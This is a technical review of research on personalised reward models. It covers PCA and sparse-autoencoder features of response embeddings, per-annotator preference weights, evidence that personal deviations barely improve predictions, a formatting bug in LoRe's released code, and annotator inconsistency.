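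Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Projecting a response's embedding onto a direction gives the response a score, so each direction can serve as a component. The analysis yields as many directions as the embedding has numbers, and Luo and colleagues kept the first 50. Because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, they also included the reverse of each, which made 100 scoring functions. Using more brought little further improvement.

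To adapt to a new "user", they measured how well each of the 100 functions predicted 5 or 15 example choices, gave the more accurate functions more weight and added up the weighted scores. The "users" were categories in two benchmarks, such as humour or scientific rigour, rather than individual people. On the benchmark with five such categories, this method reached 90 percent accuracy with Gemma-2B, the smaller of their two reward models, compared with 71 percent for a single trained scoring function.

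Individual components also did well on particular categories. One predicted 96 percent of choices about humour, compared with 69 percent for the single trained function. These individual results are somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues used the same examples to pick the best of 100 functions and to measure its accuracy. Some categories had fewer than 100 examples, so if all 100 functions had guessed at random, the best would still have been right about 64 percent of the time.

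Much of the benefit came from having many scoring functions to choose from. When Luo and colleagues replaced the principal components with random directions, accuracy on the five categories was 85 percent, which preserved nearly three quarters of the full gain. The principal components had a clear advantage when the embeddings came from a language model that had not been trained as a reward model. They reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the single trained function and 63 percent for random directions.

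### Why variation between responses is not disagreement

Principal components depend surprisingly little on what annotators chose. If an annotator had picked the other response in a pair, z would become −z. The analysis works from the covariance matrix

Σ = E[zzᵀ] − mmᵀ

where E denotes the average over all comparisons and m is the average of the difference vectors. Since (−z)(−z)ᵀ equals zzᵀ, the first term is the same whatever anybody chose. Choices matter only through m, and if every annotator had chosen the opposite response in every pair, even the second term would be unchanged. The analysis would return exactly the same components for a population with exactly the opposite preferences.

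Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that training a reward model nevertheless leads towards these directions, though only approximately. They assume that the difference vectors average to zero, and they approximate 1 − σ(x), where σ is the logistic function, by a straight line with an unspecified slope c. They derive Σw = (2λ/c)w, where w is the reward model's direction and λ is a positive penalty on large weights. This would be the equation for a principal component if c were positive, but c is −1/4, which gives Σw = −8λw. Variance can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0, a model that gives every response the same score. The assumption that the difference vectors average to zero also removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is the main thing a linear reward model learns from.

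Luo and colleagues found that, on one of their benchmarks, the first component predicts choices about as well as a trained scoring function. This is probably because the embeddings came from models already trained to predict preferences. In such a model, the difference between good and bad responses is likely to be one of the largest differences between embeddings. The preference information would then come from the earlier training.

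People can agree about a direction that matters to all of them. Suppose the responses in each pair differ in length, with a variance of 9, and independently in political slant, with a variance of 1. All annotators put a weight of 1 on length, but half put a weight of 1 on slant and half put a weight of −1. The first principal component is length, which accounts for 90 percent of the variation between responses. An analyst who kept only that component would discard slant, the only feature on which the annotators disagree.

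Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, provide evidence that the largest differences between options are often not the most useful for predicting choices. They had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, condense the reasons into a short list of dimensions and judge which options ranked higher on each one. They then found the direction in the embedding that best matched each dimension. They fixed the number of dimensions in advance, at 10 for moral dilemmas and films and 15 for language model responses, the latter including conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and formality.

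These 15 dimensions account for only 6.2 percent of the variance between the responses' embeddings, while the first 15 principal components would account for about 43 percent. So the reasons a language model would generate for choosing a response don't cover most of the variation that principal component analysis picks out. Some of that variation may be differences in subject matter that don't affect anyone's preferences, and some may be preferences missing from the language model's reasons.

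Wojtowicz and colleagues tested which of these explanations is right for moral dilemmas and films, but not for language model responses. About 450 people made 20 choices each about dilemmas, and about 450 did the same for films. The named dimensions captured only about half as much variance as the same number of principal components, but they predicted individuals' choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. They were also more accurate than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

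The film study also shows why people's approval of a stated reason is weak evidence that it drives their choices. In one condition, participants could accept or remove the model's statements about their tastes after each choice. They preferred the profiles that used these corrections, but the corrections did not improve predictions of their choices (a non-significant change of −0.7 points). Vodrahalli and colleagues' raters also judged whether a reason sounded right, but for somebody else's choice.

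### Sparse features of text

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) ask how the responses in a dataset differ and, separately, which of those differences predict what people choose. Principal component analysis does not separate these questions. To answer the first, they use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns a list of features and describes each input using only a few of them.

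The autoencoder's input is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a pair. It has 32 features, each corresponding to a direction in the embedding space. For each pair, it sets all but about four features to zero and approximates the difference from the rest. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of that feature and negative when the second does. Each dataset has its own autoencoder, trained on the responses but not the choices.

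A language model then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model uses it to label 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these labels correlate with its values. On average 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when they used 32 principal components. This weakens Luo and colleagues' claim that principal components are interpretable, although the two groups took their components from different embeddings.

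For the second question, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts choices from the features. The table compares its AUC with that of a fully trained reward model on five datasets. Guessing scores an AUC of 50, and the last column gives the regression's improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's. LMArena is Chatbot Arena's new name. HH-RLHF contains judgments of how helpful and harmless an assistant's responses are, and the Reddit data use upvotes on comments. In Community Alignment, annotators chose among four responses written to reflect different values.

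| Dataset | Text features | Reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 70.0 | 71.6 | 93% |
| PRISM | 67.1 | 72.2 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 68.7 | 76.9 | 70% |
| Reddit | 71.7 | 83.3 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.7 | 78.9 | 30% |

The average share is 67 percent, which is high for about four active features per pair. The results apply mainly to matters of taste, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The poor result on HH-RLHF may be partly because the features describe only the responses, and whether a refusal is a good response depends on the request. When Movva and colleagues let a regression on the full embeddings account for interactions between prompt and response, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 64.7 to 67.4.

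The number 32 reflects a choice about how finely to divide the text. Using 128 features instead increased the number of distinct, interpretable features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but did not improve predictions across the datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to six datasets, and its abstract attributes much of the predictable signal to five to ten concepts.

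The list of features also depends on the method. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025) has a language model propose written principles that explain the choices in a dataset. Movva and colleagues put ten of these principles and ten features from their own method into joint regressions on each of five datasets. In total, 34 of their 50 features and 21 of the 50 principles remained statistically significant, so each method found predictors that the other had missed.

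None of these counts is the rank of annotators' preferences. The regression and the reward model both give each response one score that applies to everybody, so a table of the scores they predict for each annotator would have rank 1 however many features they used. Recovering 93 percent of a reward model's improvement shows that a few features are nearly enough to compute the shared score, but not how many dimensions are needed to describe how people deviate from it.

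Unlike Vodrahalli and colleagues, Movva and colleagues had annotators' own reasons, because some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, a language model matched 60 percent of the explanations to at least one of the roughly four active features, compared with 33 percent for four inactive features chosen at random. The features therefore partly overlap with the reasons people give. The matching did not consider direction, so an annotator who praised a response's numbered list and one who complained about it would both have counted as matches.

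### Features that change sign between datasets

People can prefer a feature in one dataset and dislike it in another. Movva and colleagues compared twelve features general enough to appear in several datasets. For each feature, a language model judged which response in a pair showed more of it, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. They then used a regression to estimate the feature's effect on a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

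Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, whereas PRISM users disliked it, and that dislike was the largest of the twelve effects. A critical stance that stressed harms helped a response on Reddit and hurt it in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, while on LMArena refusing a request lowered it by 31 points.

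These reversals could mean that some annotators have negative weights, as some people did for abstract art in Higashi's study, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and sources of responses. The same person could enjoy a joke in a Reddit thread and dislike one in an answer about abortion, a topic that PRISM's participants often raised.

Community Alignment illustrates how much the prompt matters. Emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question in these comparisons. For instance, a user who wanted ideas for elegant formal clothes got advice on renting or buying second-hand. The same annotators might welcome that advice if they had asked how to shop responsibly.

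If people like a quality in responses to some prompts and dislike it in responses to others, a weighted sum may need two components for that quality, one for each kind of prompt, even when everyone agrees on which prompts are which. A model with more components could therefore predict choices better because it handles different prompts better, even if people don't differ in more ways.

### How much individual annotators' weights vary

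Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much annotators differ. For each feature, they fitted a model that gives every annotator a personal weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. Annotators agree about a feature when β is large and τ is small. If τ is large relative to β, some annotators' weights have the opposite sign from the average.

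| Feature | Average weight (β) | Standard deviation (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Drafts in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The choice between prose and lists divides annotators far more than any other feature. Most people prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate, using a bell curve, that 18 percent prefer prose. The same calculation gives about 10 percent who like an emphasis on sustainability and 4 percent who dislike direct, practical suggestions. Hardly anyone cares whether a response mentions food. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves, the rankings of 31 features by standard deviation were fairly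 similar, with a correlation of 0.77.

This is direct evidence that real annotators of chatbot responses differ in how much they value some qualities, and that some annotators like qualities that others dislike. It doesn't show how many dimensions their preferences have, because the model treats each feature separately. The two most divisive features both concern formatting, and they may reflect a single taste if the people who like prose in general also like drafts without a template. Counting dimensions would require estimating how all 31 weights vary together, and Movva and colleagues note that most annotators made too few choices to estimate many weights at once.

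They tested whether adjusting one weight for each annotator improves predictions. They first fitted a shared model to the annotators with the fewest choices. For each of the other annotators, they then adjusted only the weight on prose versus lists, using up to 16 of that annotator's conversations. With 16 conversations, AUC on the annotator's remaining choices rose by 1.1 points. With fewer conversations, the gain was larger when the responses in them differed strongly in format.

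A gain of 1.1 points is small for the most divisive feature in the dataset, but personalising more features might add to it. Movva and colleagues limited the experiment to formatting because a model that adapts to each user's politics could trap people in echo chambers.

The studies in the table define a dimension very differently. Only the analyses in the last two rows estimate separate weights for individuals, and only one of the two is about chatbot responses.

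| Study | What counts as a dimension | Number | Data | Annotator identity used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | A category of reasons that GPT-4o gave for people's choices | 21 | 18,319 Chatbot Arena comparisons | No |
| Luo and colleagues | A direction in which the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses differ | 50, plus their reverses | 550,000 comparisons, partly labelled by GPT models | No |
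| Wojtowicz and colleagues, chatbot responses | A theme in reasons written by a language model | 15 | Language model responses, without human choices | No |
| Movva and colleagues, pooled analysis | A sparse feature of the difference between two responses | 32 per dataset | Seven preference datasets | No |
| Movva and colleagues, personal weights | The same kind of feature, with a weight for each annotator | 31, fitted one at a time | Community Alignment | Yes |
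| Wojtowicz and colleagues, dilemmas and films | A theme in reasons written by a language model, with a weight for each person | 10 per subject | 20 choices from each of 899 people | Yes |

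## Whether personal weights predict real people's choices

Movva and colleagues found that annotators in Community Alignment differ in how much they like lists, and that adjusting this one weight for each person slightly improves predictions. Eldagla and colleagues tested a full set of personal weights on Community Alignment and PRISM and found no reliable benefit.

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, fits the shared direction and the personal deviations together. They then set every deviation to zero, leaving one reward model for everybody, and check whether it predicts held-out comparisons less accurately.

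### Setting every deviation to zero

From the Community Alignment dataset, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 annotators who had English conversations and at least 50 pairs of responses each, with a median of 225 pairs. These annotators chose among four responses at a time, so one choice can yield three pairs, and 225 pairs probably represent about 75 choices. The median for all the dataset's annotators is close to that, at 67 comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset.

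The components are directions in the embedding of Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model. Skywork-Reward's own scores predicted 64.0 percent of held-out choices, and the fitted model with five or more components predicted 3.0 percentage points more (plus or minus 0.4). Setting each person's deviation from the shared direction to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points (plus or minus 0.19), so the shared direction accounts for essentially the whole gain.

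That comparison is less informative than it looks. Eldagla and colleagues chose the model's penalties by accuracy on validation data, and the chosen penalty on the deviations was 1,000 times as heavy as the one on the shared direction and the heaviest they tried. A penalty this heavy pushes the deviations towards zero, so removing them could hardly matter.

They therefore repeated the test with nine penalties between 0 and 16. None produced a gain distinguishable from noise. With a penalty of 0, the change was −0.12 points, plus or minus 0.24. There was also no distinguishable gain among the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250. A gain of several points would have been obvious, but one of a few tenths of a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

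With a single component, a personal weight can change an annotator's predicted choices only by turning negative, which reverses all of them. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits. In LAPIS, 9.6 percent of the art raters had weights pointing away from the population's, but the heavy penalty in these fits makes reversals rarer.

Personal weights didn't help with new annotators either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the components and the population term to 140 annotators, then kept both fixed and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60. The table gives accuracy on the new annotators' remaining choices, averaged over three runs.

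| Pairs from each new annotator | Skywork-Reward | Shared direction | With personal deviation | Change from deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 (±1.3) |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 (±1.0) |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 (±0.4) |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 (±0.3) |

With few pairs, the deviations from the shared direction mostly fitted noise. Even with 50 pairs, they predicted a new annotator's choices no better than the shared direction did, which worked about as well for new annotators as for those in the training data.

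### PRISM and the shared direction

Eldagla and colleagues also used data from 1,029 PRISM participants, with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. A participant's own direction predicted their choices no better than that of another participant picked at random. The shared direction again did better than Skywork-Reward, with 63.3 percent compared to 59.0 percent.

The shared direction had a larger advantage in a separate fit on Community Alignment, scoring 70.5 percent against 63.6 percent for Skywork-Reward. The gain over the base model was 3 points in one set of fits and 7 in another, so the small error bars understate the uncertainty about its size.

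The shared direction is a single linear scoring function, which an ordinary reward model could in principle learn. Yet when Eldagla and colleagues fitted one direction by logistic regression, its accuracy was only 64.9 percent on Community Alignment and 57.6 percent on PRISM. The difference must come from the fitting procedure, perhaps from the penalty on large weights. When they flipped half the labels at random, accuracy fell to chance on both datasets, so the gain depends on annotators' choices.

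The direction learned from PRISM carried over only partly to Community Alignment, where it predicted 59.8 percent of held-out choices, better than chance but worse than Skywork-Reward. Scores from the directions learned on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.61, so they often ranked responses similarly. We can't tell whether the loss of accuracy comes from the different people or the different responses.

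The angle between two directions is a poor guide to how similar their predictions are. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into random halves and fitted a direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the direction fitted to one half predicted 67.0 percent of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2 percent for the direction fitted to that other half. This doesn't show that individuals agree, because two large random groups will have nearly the same average preferences even if their members disagree sharply.

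It is also unclear what the shared direction rewards. It aligned more closely with seven of eleven named concepts than random directions would, but the largest cosine, for confidence, was only 0.08. The concept directions depend on the language model that wrote the examples. When Eldagla and colleagues generated six of them with two different models, the two versions of each direction had an average cosine of 0.67, and the cosine for repetition was −0.25. Length doesn't explain the result, since choosing the response with more words was right only 51 percent of the time.

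### Tests with planted preferences

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method can find personal preferences by running it on their 60 simulated annotators, whose preferences they had set themselves. In one split, a direction fitted to the whole population predicted 52 percent of choices, while each annotator's own fitted direction predicted 91 percent. Over four runs, using an annotator's own direction instead of someone else's raised accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points.

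The simulation was an easy case because its annotators were perfectly consistent and Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs on which an annotator would have been nearly indifferent. The method still matched only about half of the annotators to their own planted direction.

The other test used PRISM's real responses. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the embedding, removed the existing preference along it and added an artificial one that made two groups of participants prefer opposite ends. With 15 comparisons per participant, accuracy rose from about 54 percent without the artificial preference to 83 percent with it. Personal directions then reached 88 percent, while a single global direction reached 57 percent.

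This shows that 15 comparisons can be enough to detect a personal preference, but the planted preference was very large, at half the length of a typical difference between two responses. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a difference vector extends along a randomly chosen direction by about 1/64 of its length, so the artificial signal was about 32 times as large as the natural variation along such a direction. Making the signal eight times stronger left accuracy at 83 percent, which suggests that even the weakest planted signal was already about as easy to find as it could be. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker or take a different form.

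### The formatting error in LoRe's code

This finding of no benefit conflicts with LoRe's published result on PRISM, where personal weights added 8.5 points. Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe's released code as a baseline and report two errors in it. One was in an optional penalty meant to keep the components close to the base reward model's direction. The code loaded a column from an internal layer of the model instead of that direction.

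The other error was more serious. The code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected response as a list, so the language model received the rejected text wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. The brackets alone were enough to identify the rejected response. The held-out comparisons had the same flaw, so LoRe predicted about 98 percent of them correctly. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically and dropped the turns with no rejected response, accuracy fell to about 59 percent, roughly the same as the base reward model's.

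According to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that a preprocessing bug had affected LoRe's reported accuracies. Outsiders can check the released code but not the correspondence, and Bose's team doesn't appear to have published a correction. The LoRe paper of April 2025 reports 71.0 percent on PRISM, which matches neither of the two figures.

The bug doesn't fully explain the published result. If the brackets had been in the data used for that result, LoRe should have scored far above 71 percent. A single reward model using the same embeddings could also have detected them, but Bose and colleagues report only 62.5 percent for theirs. The experiments in the paper may have used a different version of the code. In the rerun by Lee and colleagues, LoRe and a single reward model both scored about 60 percent on PRISM, which is independent evidence against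 the 8.5-point gain. We can't tell from either error whether LoRe's results on TL;DR summaries are correct.

Eldagla and colleagues also found that the corrected LoRe scored 3.2 points lower than Skywork-Reward on Community Alignment. It predicted 99.5 percent of its training choices but only 61 percent of the held-out ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data. They ran it without its optional penalty, which they describe as its most favourable setting. The 6.2-point gap between the two methods therefore reflects how well each avoids overfitting and is weak evidence about whether people differ.

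Few newer evaluations of personalised reward models test whether the models predict a user's own choices. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), five annotators checked the responses in 2,830 pairs against given rubrics. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models on human ratings of personalised responses, but the models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper notes that the user would ideally be the judge.

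### Whether annotators mostly agree

The missing benefit has three plausible explanations. Annotators may mostly agree about these responses, they may differ too little or have made too few choices for a model to learn the differences, or the embedding may not represent what they disagree about.

Community Alignment's annotators clearly do not all have the same preferences. They had to rank responses only by their own opinions, preferences, values and interests, so they had no common rubric. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18 percent of them prefer prose to lists, unlike the majority.

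Disagreement is also common in other datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored the responses in each of 12,000 pairs. After excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. On 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

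The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
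| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. But personal weights help only if those tastes carry over from one prompt to the next, as a lasting preference for short answers would. Disagreements over ambiguous prompts may not carry over. For example, when a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response described what the server does and the other imitated its command line. Knowing which of these an annotator expected does little to predict their choice on a prompt about hot pots.

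Even for length and format, the table can't show that an annotator's tastes hold from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts and didn't check whether the same annotators kept choosing the shorter response. An annotator might want a brief answer about necklaces and a long one about quantum mechanics.

People clearly disagree, but most of the disagreement that a personal weight could predict may be small compared with the preferences they share. In Community Alignment, 18 percent of annotators went against the majority on lists, so the shared weight at least has the right sign for the other 82 percent.

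### Why one personal weight helped and many did not

Movva and colleagues' gain of up to 1.1 points came from the same dataset, but the two tests differ in several important ways, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators tested | 200 with English conversations and at least 50 pairs | The half who made the most choices |
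| What varies between people | Weights on 1 to 20 components | The weight on prose versus lists |
| Where the components come from | Annotators' choices | The text of the responses |
| Baseline | A shared direction fitted to the same annotators | A shared model fitted to the other half |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |
| Gain from personal weights | None detected | Up to 1.1 points |

The source of the components probably matters most. Movva and colleagues already had a feature for prose versus lists, found by comparing response texts, and had estimated that annotators differ on it more than on anything else. They needed to learn only one number per person, starting from the population's weight. Eldagla and colleagues' model had to find the directions on which people differ among 4,096 dimensions, using only the choices of 200 people, and then estimate several weights for each person.

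The baselines also differ, which may exaggerate how much the single weight helps. If the active annotators as a group care less about lists than the less active ones whose choices were used to fit the shared model, adjusting the weight for each active annotator would improve predictions even if the active annotators all had the same taste. Eldagla and colleagues' main test avoids this problem because a difference common to all 200 annotators becomes part of the shared direction.

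Finally, AUC can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model predicts a 60 percent chance that an annotator picks the list, and the annotator's personal weight raises this to 75 percent. The predicted choice is the same, so accuracy doesn't change. But the higher probability moves this comparison up the model's ranking, and AUC increases if the new ranking is better.

### Small differences and few choices

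A rough calculation shows that knowing individual annotators' tastes may improve predictions only slightly, even when those tastes are divisive. Suppose shared preferences alone produce log-odds with a variance of 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 67 percent, close to what Eldagla and colleagues observed. Suppose also that people's weights on prose versus lists have a standard deviation of 0.42, as Movva and colleagues estimated. Knowing every annotator's exact weight would then raise accuracy by between one and two percentage points, depending on how many pairs differ in format.

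A model has to estimate the weight from a person's choices, which loses some of this gain. With fifty independent comparisons, the estimate is still useful because its error variance is about 0.1, compared with a variance of 0.18 between people. With 15 comparisons, as in PRISM, the error variance is about 0.3, and a personal estimate would be worse than the population average unless the model shrank it heavily toward that average. If other tastes vary less between people than this one, PRISM has too few choices per person to estimate each one separately.

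Weak or thinly sampled differences are therefore a good explanation for the PRISM result, but a less convincing one for Community Alignment, where personal weights didn't improve predictions even for annotators with more than 200 pairs. But those pairs overlap, and finding the right directions depends on the number of people, so collecting more choices from each person doesn't fully solve that problem. The small gain that Movva and colleagues found suggests that personal differences exist in this dataset and can improve predictions by about a point when a model is given the directions to use.

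### Inconsistent annotators

The calculation assumed that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with fixed weights and random variation around them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotators have no underlying preference on some questions. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer a question to be cooperative, then answer the same question differently months later.

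Some PRISM participants scored nearly the same prompt and response more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs, and in 20 percent of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless a few consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs or the median leaves out people who were never inconsistent.

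In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt and response were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 57 percent of these the annotator had no real preference. For example, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 32 percent, they thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot, as when someone gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. These percentages cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how often annotators lack preferences in general.

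Inconsistent choices reduce the accuracy of personal weights more than that of shared weights. We estimate a shared direction from 200 people's choices, which averages out much of the noise, but we have only one person's choices to estimate how that person deviates from it. A dataset can therefore be reliable enough to estimate shared preferences but too noisy to estimate individual differences.

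Noise can also change the apparent majority view. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half's harm ratings averaged 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Part of this gap could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If inconsistent annotators really are more permissive, filtering them out removes a lasting difference of opinion along with the noise. The 18.6 percent figure is also based on ratings of prompts, so we can't infer from it how many comparisons between responses would change.

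Forced choices add another kind of noise when people find several responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. At least two responses had majority approval on 79 percent of the 107 prompts. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and independent answers at that rate would by chance produce almost the same figure, 80 percent. The result is still relevant, because a person who would accept two responses but has to pick one may pick almost at random, which reveals little about their tastes.

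### What the embedding leaves out

Skywork-Reward was trained on comparisons pooled across people, which may discard information that distinguishes one person from another. Barreto and colleagues found signs of this when they refit the last layer of an ordinary reward model and it failed to capture simulated raters' individual preferences.

If people disagree about a quality that Skywork-Reward's embedding doesn't represent, Eldagla and colleagues' method would miss the disagreement and still pass both of their planted-preference tests. In one test, they computed simulated annotators' choices from the embeddings, so those choices depended only on qualities the embedding represents. In the other, which used PRISM, they added the signal directly to the embedding.

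For format, though, a missing representation seems unlikely to explain the result. Eldagla and colleagues computed a formatting direction from each of two separate halves of their examples, and the two directions had a cosine of at least 0.98. So the embedding represents format clearly, and Movva and colleagues showed that annotators in this dataset differ on at least one aspect of it. The personal weights must have failed to capture that difference for another reason, most likely because it was too small to detect among other variation.

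The embedding could still hide disagreements about values. In Eldagla and colleagues' concept library, the directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98. If one annotator cared mainly about safety and another about a response's moral outlook, a linear model using this embedding would have great difficulty telling them apart, even with hundreds of choices from each.

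## How the responses on offer limit the dimensions that can be found

A disagreement can also be lost before any model is fitted. If two annotators differ only in how much they value warmth, and every response they see is equally warm, their choices won't reveal the difference. Uniform responses may partly explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from personal weights on PRISM. They are a less likely explanation for the same result on Community Alignment, because its creators deliberately made the responses diverse.

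### The limit in the worked example

If scores are a linear function of an embedding, an annotator's choice depends only on the difference between the two embeddings, as *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out. We can collect these differences in a matrix Q, with a row for every quality that matters to at least one annotator and a column for every pair of responses. If W holds each annotator's weights on all those qualities, the table of log-odds is L = WQ, and

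rank(L) ≤ min(rank(W), rank(Q))

The rank of Q is the number of independent ways in which the responses differ. A table of rank 2 may therefore mean that people judge on two scales, or that they judge on twenty and the responses differ in only two ways.

In the worked example, removing every pair that differs in warmth leaves only the detail pair. The table below adds a pair with twice the difference in detail, and separately shows what happens if more detailed responses are also always warmer.

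| Annotator | Weights (detail, warmth) | Only detail differs: (1, 0) | Only detail differs: (2, 0) | Both rise together: (1, 1) | Both rise together: (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleo | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dan | (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

When the responses differ only in detail, one column of the table is twice the other, so the table has rank 1 even though the annotators' weights still vary in two dimensions. Ben appears to have no preferences. More such comparisons would improve the estimate of each annotator's weight on detail but give no information about their weights on warmth.

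When detail and warmth rise together, the rank is again 1. Ada cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth, but they make the same choices with the same probabilities. An analyst would then make a different mistake and conclude that Ada, Ben and Cleo agree completely.

The number of responses per prompt also limits how many dimensions can be found. Four responses to one prompt have at most three independent differences, so even if a million people judged them, the table of their judgments could not have a rank above 3.

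With many prompts, the strict limit rarely matters because any two texts differ in many small ways, but differences that are too small are a more common problem. If the responses in a pair differ by 0.1 units of warmth instead of 1, Ben chooses the warmer one 55 percent of the time instead of 88 percent. For an annotator whose weight on warmth is close to zero, estimating that weight equally well would take about a hundred times as many comparisons with differences of 0.1 as with differences of 1. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a general version of this result. Its bound on a fitted reward model's error weights the error in each direction by how much the compared responses vary along it, so it permits very large errors in directions where they barely vary.

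### What 15,000 people chose

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment, examines whether this happens with real language models. The researchers, most of them at Meta, compared the values people prefer in chatbot responses with the values that models express.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four short responses to each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, wrote all the responses. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for different perspectives on a given value dimension, then picked one response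 at each end of the dimension and one balanced response.

For 70 percent of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two axes of the World Values Survey's map, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. The rest concerned gender roles or individualism. On the two map axes, a secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. A participant's position on each axis was the average score of the responses they chose, excluding prompts where they chose the default.

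In all five countries the scores had a single peak near "balanced", with many people in each of the four quadrants around it. The researchers conclude that people within each country differ substantially. That is plausible, but the spread of the scores is weak evidence for it, because each score comes from very few choices. About 14 of the twenty prompts are on the two axes, or seven per axis if evenly split. Americans chose the default response 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent, which leaves about three scored choices per axis for a typical American and four or five for a typical Indian.

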